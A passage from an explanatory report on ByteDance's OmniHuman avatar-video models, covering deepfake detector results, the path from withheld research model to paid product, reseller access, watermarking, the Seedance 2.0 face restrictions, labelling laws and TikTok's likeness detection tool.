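These results overturn the September finding that detectors performed close to chance on such videos. They do not show whether TwinD would work at a strict threshold, because they are AUROC scores, and DeepFake-Adapter also looked nearly perfect on that measure.

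TwinD had an AUROC of 89.4% on 952 still images from Dreamina, the international name of ByteDance's image and video service. Tan and colleagues collected the images by searching social media for posts with the relevant tags. The set contains no OmniHuman videos, so the result cannot show whether TwinD would detect them.

The closest available substitutes are other audio-driven models. TwinD had an AUROC of 92.1% on OmniAvatar and 92.9% on FantasyTalking, though it had trained on neither. ByteDance compared OmniAvatar with OmniHuman-1.5. OmniHuman-1 also uses a decoder, so the same approach could plausibly work on its videos, but decoders differ, and TwinD's accuracy varied between generators.

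The traces are also easy to damage. When Yermakov and colleagues added faint random noise, with a standard deviation of about 3% of the brightness range, TwinD's AUROC on the public-speaking clips fell from 95.8% to 55.8%. Shrinking the faces to 64 pixels across reduced its result on TalkingHeadBench from 98.5% to 65.8%. The researchers shrank the faces by discarding pixels without averaging them, so ordinary resizing might do less harm. TwinD performed better under blur and JPEG compression, which its training had included.

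## From a withheld model to a public product

A detector can only examine the finished video, but ByteDance can intervene earlier as long as it runs the model on its own servers. It can refuse a photograph, ask who the user is, or mark a video before anyone downloads it.

### The notice of February 2025

Lin and colleagues wrote on the project page that they did not offer "services/downloads anywhere" and had no social-media accounts for the project. They promised updates and warned readers about "fraudulent information". One of them gave the same answer on Hugging Face to a visitor who had found ByteDance's clips on a website full of advertising links.

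The warning was about people who pretended to offer the model, not about frauds that others might commit with it. The researchers gave no reason for withholding the model. Their ethics note covered only the pictures and recordings in the demonstrations, which they said they had used solely to show what the research could do. They offered to delete any that raised concerns, but a person who objected to appearing in a clip had to find the page and write to the team. The researchers did not say they had asked anyone's permission beforehand.

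Gülen (2025), in *OmniHuman-1 creates full-body AI avatars from a single image*, thought ByteDance had probably held the model back because of worries about deepfakes. Schwartz called OmniHuman a research project "for now" but expected practical uses soon, noting that ByteDance already ran a video generator called Jimeng (the Chinese version of Dreamina). TechStory's *ByteDance launches ultra realistic human videos sparking deepfake fears* reported, at second hand, that ByteDance had promised safeguards if it ever made the model public.

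That promise fits Schwartz's guess better than Gülen's. ByteDance was offering updates and discussing the terms of a release, so it was at least considering one, whereas Microsoft had said it did not intend to release VASA-1.

### On sale within seven months

By 28 August 2025, anyone with a Dreamina account could use OmniHuman-1. Dreamina's *OmniHuman AI* (2025), a guide published that day, lists the steps: log in, upload a clear picture, choose between two settings called Avatar Pro and Avatar Turbo, type a script, pick a voice and download the video a few minutes later. Dreamina advertised free credits and did not ask for a credit card. The service may have opened before the guide appeared, so the wait for public access was just under seven months at most.

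Dreamina added a text-to-speech tool, so users did not have to supply a recording. The tool's ready-made voices would not sound like the person in the picture, but users could still upload their own audio, including a cloned voice.

The next version reached the public much faster. Jiang and colleagues published the OmniHuman-1.5 paper on 26 August 2025, two days before Dreamina's guide to the first version. Runware, a company that resells access to AI models, gives 27 August as the release date. Dreamina (2025) was offering version 1.5 by 26 September, the date of its second guide. Users could now describe a character's actions, direct the camera and put several characters in one scene.

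Dreamina also changed its description of the first version. In August it promised "extraordinarily realistic avatar videos". In September it said that OmniHuman-1 made "only basic talking avatars", which mostly stayed in place and followed the audio. Both guides are advertisements, and the second was promoting an upgrade. But the later description adds to the evidence from Kuaishou's tests that ByteDance sold the public a more limited model than the one in the research paper.

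BytePlus, the ByteDance business that sells AI models to companies outside China, also sells software developers access to OmniHuman through an interface that their programs can call. Resellers offer the model too. fal's *Bytedance Omnihuman API* covers the original version, and Picsart's *ByteDance* lists version 1.5 under BytePlus. A forger can use such a service without a data-centre chip or the skill to run one. ModelsLab's *Omnihuman* lists a price of $0.168 per second, or about $5 for a 30-second clip.

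ByteDance does not appear to have published the weights, the learned numbers needed to run the model independently. Users asked for them in a Hugging Face discussion in February 2025, but the paper's page there has no model files attached, and ModelsLab lists OmniHuman as closed source. Keeping the weights private means every video passes through a company's servers, where staff can keep records or close an account. Resale weakens that control, because the reseller may know who made a video while ByteDance sees only the reseller's account.

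In October 2026, Webrazzi's *ByteDance, tek görselden 5 dakikaya kadar video üreten OmniHuman 2.0'ı kullanıma sundu* (2026) announced the release of OmniHuman 2.0, which makes videos of up to 300 seconds from one picture and a recording. EvoLink's *OmniHuman-1.5 Digital Human Video Generation* gives a limit of 35 seconds of audio for the previous version. The increase leaves room for a sales pitch or a politician's complete statement rather than just an advertisement. The limit alone does not show whether quality lasts through the final minute, and faces were known to drift in longer videos.

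| Version | Date | Who could use it | Maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniHuman-1, research model | February 2025 | ByteDance only | Samples of up to 25 seconds |
| OmniHuman-1, product | By 28 August 2025 | Dreamina users; later or earlier, developers | Not stated |
| OmniHuman-1.5 | 27 August 2025 (Runware); on Dreamina by 26 September | Dreamina users and developers | 35 seconds of audio (EvoLink) |
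| OmniHuman 2.0 | By 15 October 2026 | Released, according to Webrazzi | 300 seconds |

### What protected the person in the photograph

Neither Dreamina guide mentions checking that the person in the photograph has consented, reviewing the finished video or adding a watermark. The only barrier they describe is the login. These are marketing pages, so they may omit safeguards that Dreamina had. Still, the August guide recommends OmniHuman to influencers for making avatars that resemble them and to studios for making "digital doubles", without raising the obvious issue of consent for the doubles.

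The evidence for hidden marks is better, though it comes from more than a year later. TikTok opened a free checking tool in November 2026, and according to *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026), in the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес, it reads invisible watermarks and metadata (information stored in a file alongside the picture) from ByteDance's own apps, including Dreamina and the video editor CapCut. Dreamina must have been marking at least some of its output by then, so OmniHuman videos made on it probably carry such marks. Videos bought through BytePlus may not, since the article named only consumer apps.

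The rival developers who tested OmniHuman compared lip-sync, movement and picture quality. They were not testing which photographs the service would refuse, so their results cannot establish whether it screened for celebrities or asked for consent. A useful test would include private people as well as celebrities, because a filter can check for famous faces using a list but has no such list of private people.

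### Seedance 2.0 and the faces of real people

ByteDance's best-documented decision about photographs of real people concerned a different product, Seedance 2.0, a general video generator that also produces sound. It entered open testing on Jimeng on 7 February 2026. Two days later, Pan Tianhong, the founder of a Chinese technology channel, posted a demonstration in which the model recreated his voice, his office and a rear view of his body from a single photo. He called the results "terrifying". Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that ByteDance restricted the model within three days of its release.

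TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports that Seedance could imitate a person's voice from a photo of their face without permission, which was the ability that caused the most concern. Since a photo contains no sound, the model had most likely learned Pan's voice from his many published videos and connected it with his face, though ByteDance has not disclosed the training data. If so, this would work far less well on someone who rarely appears online.

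Jimeng then blocked direct uploads of celebrity faces and required users to verify their identity before making videos of themselves. An employee told Chinese media that the service would restrict the use of real people as reference material. Sixth Tone described the restrictions as temporary.

A Seedance clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely. In an AFP report carried by LexisNexis, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, said that Seedance "operates without meaningful safeguards against infringement". ByteDance told AFP on 15 February that it would strengthen its safeguards. By then, Disney and Paramount Skydance had sent ByteDance legal letters. Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026) reported that the company was rushing to stop users from making deepfakes of celebrities.

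Some of those clips may have been older than the block on uploads, but such a block also doesn't stop a user from typing an actor's name. The studios had a commercial interest in complaining, and viral clips can't show how often a filter fails. But the clips do show that people outside ByteDance were making celebrity deepfakes with the model, which the Dreamina guides don't reveal.

ByteDance added watermarks and copyright filters when it resumed the rollout abroad, The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) reported on 31 March. CapCut also blocked input images containing real faces, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks later, BytePlus began selling Seedance 2.0 to developers overseas, CnTechPost's *ByteDance opens Seedance 2.0 API globally as OpenAI retreats* (2026)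 reported. The DeepLearning.AI article ties the face block to CapCut, so business customers may have worked under different rules.

Worldwide sale to developers began about nine weeks after the first restrictions. By 31 July, ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) had introduced a successor, Seedance 2.5, which accepts up to 30 images, ten video clips and ten recordings as references for one video.

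The episode makes the omission in the OmniHuman guides harder to excuse. Dreamina had been offering OmniHuman for more than five months when ByteDance decided to require an identity check for photographs of real people in Seedance. Copying CapCut's ban on real faces would defeat most of OmniHuman's purpose, but ByteDance could require users to prove that the face is theirs, as Jimeng did. An advertising agency with an actor's written consent would then need another way to prove permission. Sixth Tone covered only Seedance and did not report whether Jimeng extended the check to OmniHuman.

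### Labels, and TikTok's search for faces

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, days after Dreamina published its first OmniHuman guide. They require a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. ByteDance already had its own rule for Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. The platform told creators to "prominently label" AI-generated content weeks after China's regulator published its first draft rules for generative AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Amid AI Content Boom in China, Douyin Vows Greater Scrutiny*.

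In the European Union, transparency rules under the AI Act began to apply in August 2026. Article 50 requires companies that supply generators to make their output detectable by machine, and requires professional users to disclose deepfakes. Fraudsters will ignore the disclosure requirement. The detection requirement is more useful against fraud because the supplier marks the file before the fraudster receives it, but it protects nobody if the fraudster can remove the mark or uses a generator that adds none.

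TikTok announced the worldwide launch of its likeness detection tool on 20 November 2026. Priyadarshini (2026), in *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*, had reported a trial in July. CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026), an AFP report, says that politicians and accounts with many followers can use it to find and report AI-generated videos that show them without their consent. TikTok is introducing it gradually, with elections due in Italy, France and Greece in 2027. (TikTok pays AFP to check facts on the platform in several countries.)

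A public figure first proves their identity to an outside company. They can then receive notifications about possible matches (Kitson, 2026, *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*). They review the matches and can send a complaint to TikTok's moderators.

Finding a politician's face is easier than separating deepfakes from the many real interviews and speeches online, so false positives are again a problem. Letting the politician decide helps, because she knows whether she gave a speech. But the video may stay online and gain views until she or her staff look at the notification.

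The tool does little for private individuals. People with few followers do not qualify for it, and TikTok cannot search video calls or private messages on other services.

Anyone can use the free checker without registering, and it takes videos of up to 100 megabytes. It cannot recognise videos from other companies' generators, so a negative result does not mean that a video is real. A positive result for a suspected OmniHuman clip would be valuable evidence that the file came from a ByteDance app, but it might not identify the model, because Dreamina also offers Seedance.

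### Staged release or short delay

A sympathetic observer could call this a staged release. ByteDance showed OmniHuman to researchers first, promised safeguards, opened it through a service that requires an account, and kept the weights private. When Seedance caused alarm, the company restricted it within days, and its apps now leave marks that a public tool can read. If ByteDance had openly released the weights in February 2025, users could have bypassed all of these controls.

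The release dates are hard to reconcile with growing caution. OmniHuman-1 became a product almost seven months after its paper, while version 1.5 took a month or less. In between, ByteDance's published guides promoted realism, speed and ease of use and did not mention consent. The stronger safeguards came later and mostly elsewhere, after a viral video, letters from Hollywood lawyers and a change in European law.

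Even the original delay isn't clear evidence of concern about deepfakes, because ByteDance would have needed several months anyway to make a research model fast and cheap enough for ordinary customers. A dated record of the checks its engineers added between February and August 2025 would help show how much of the delay was due to caution and how much to product development. The rules that BytePlus imposes on resellers would also help, since a customer who pays $5 for a clip may never deal with ByteDance.
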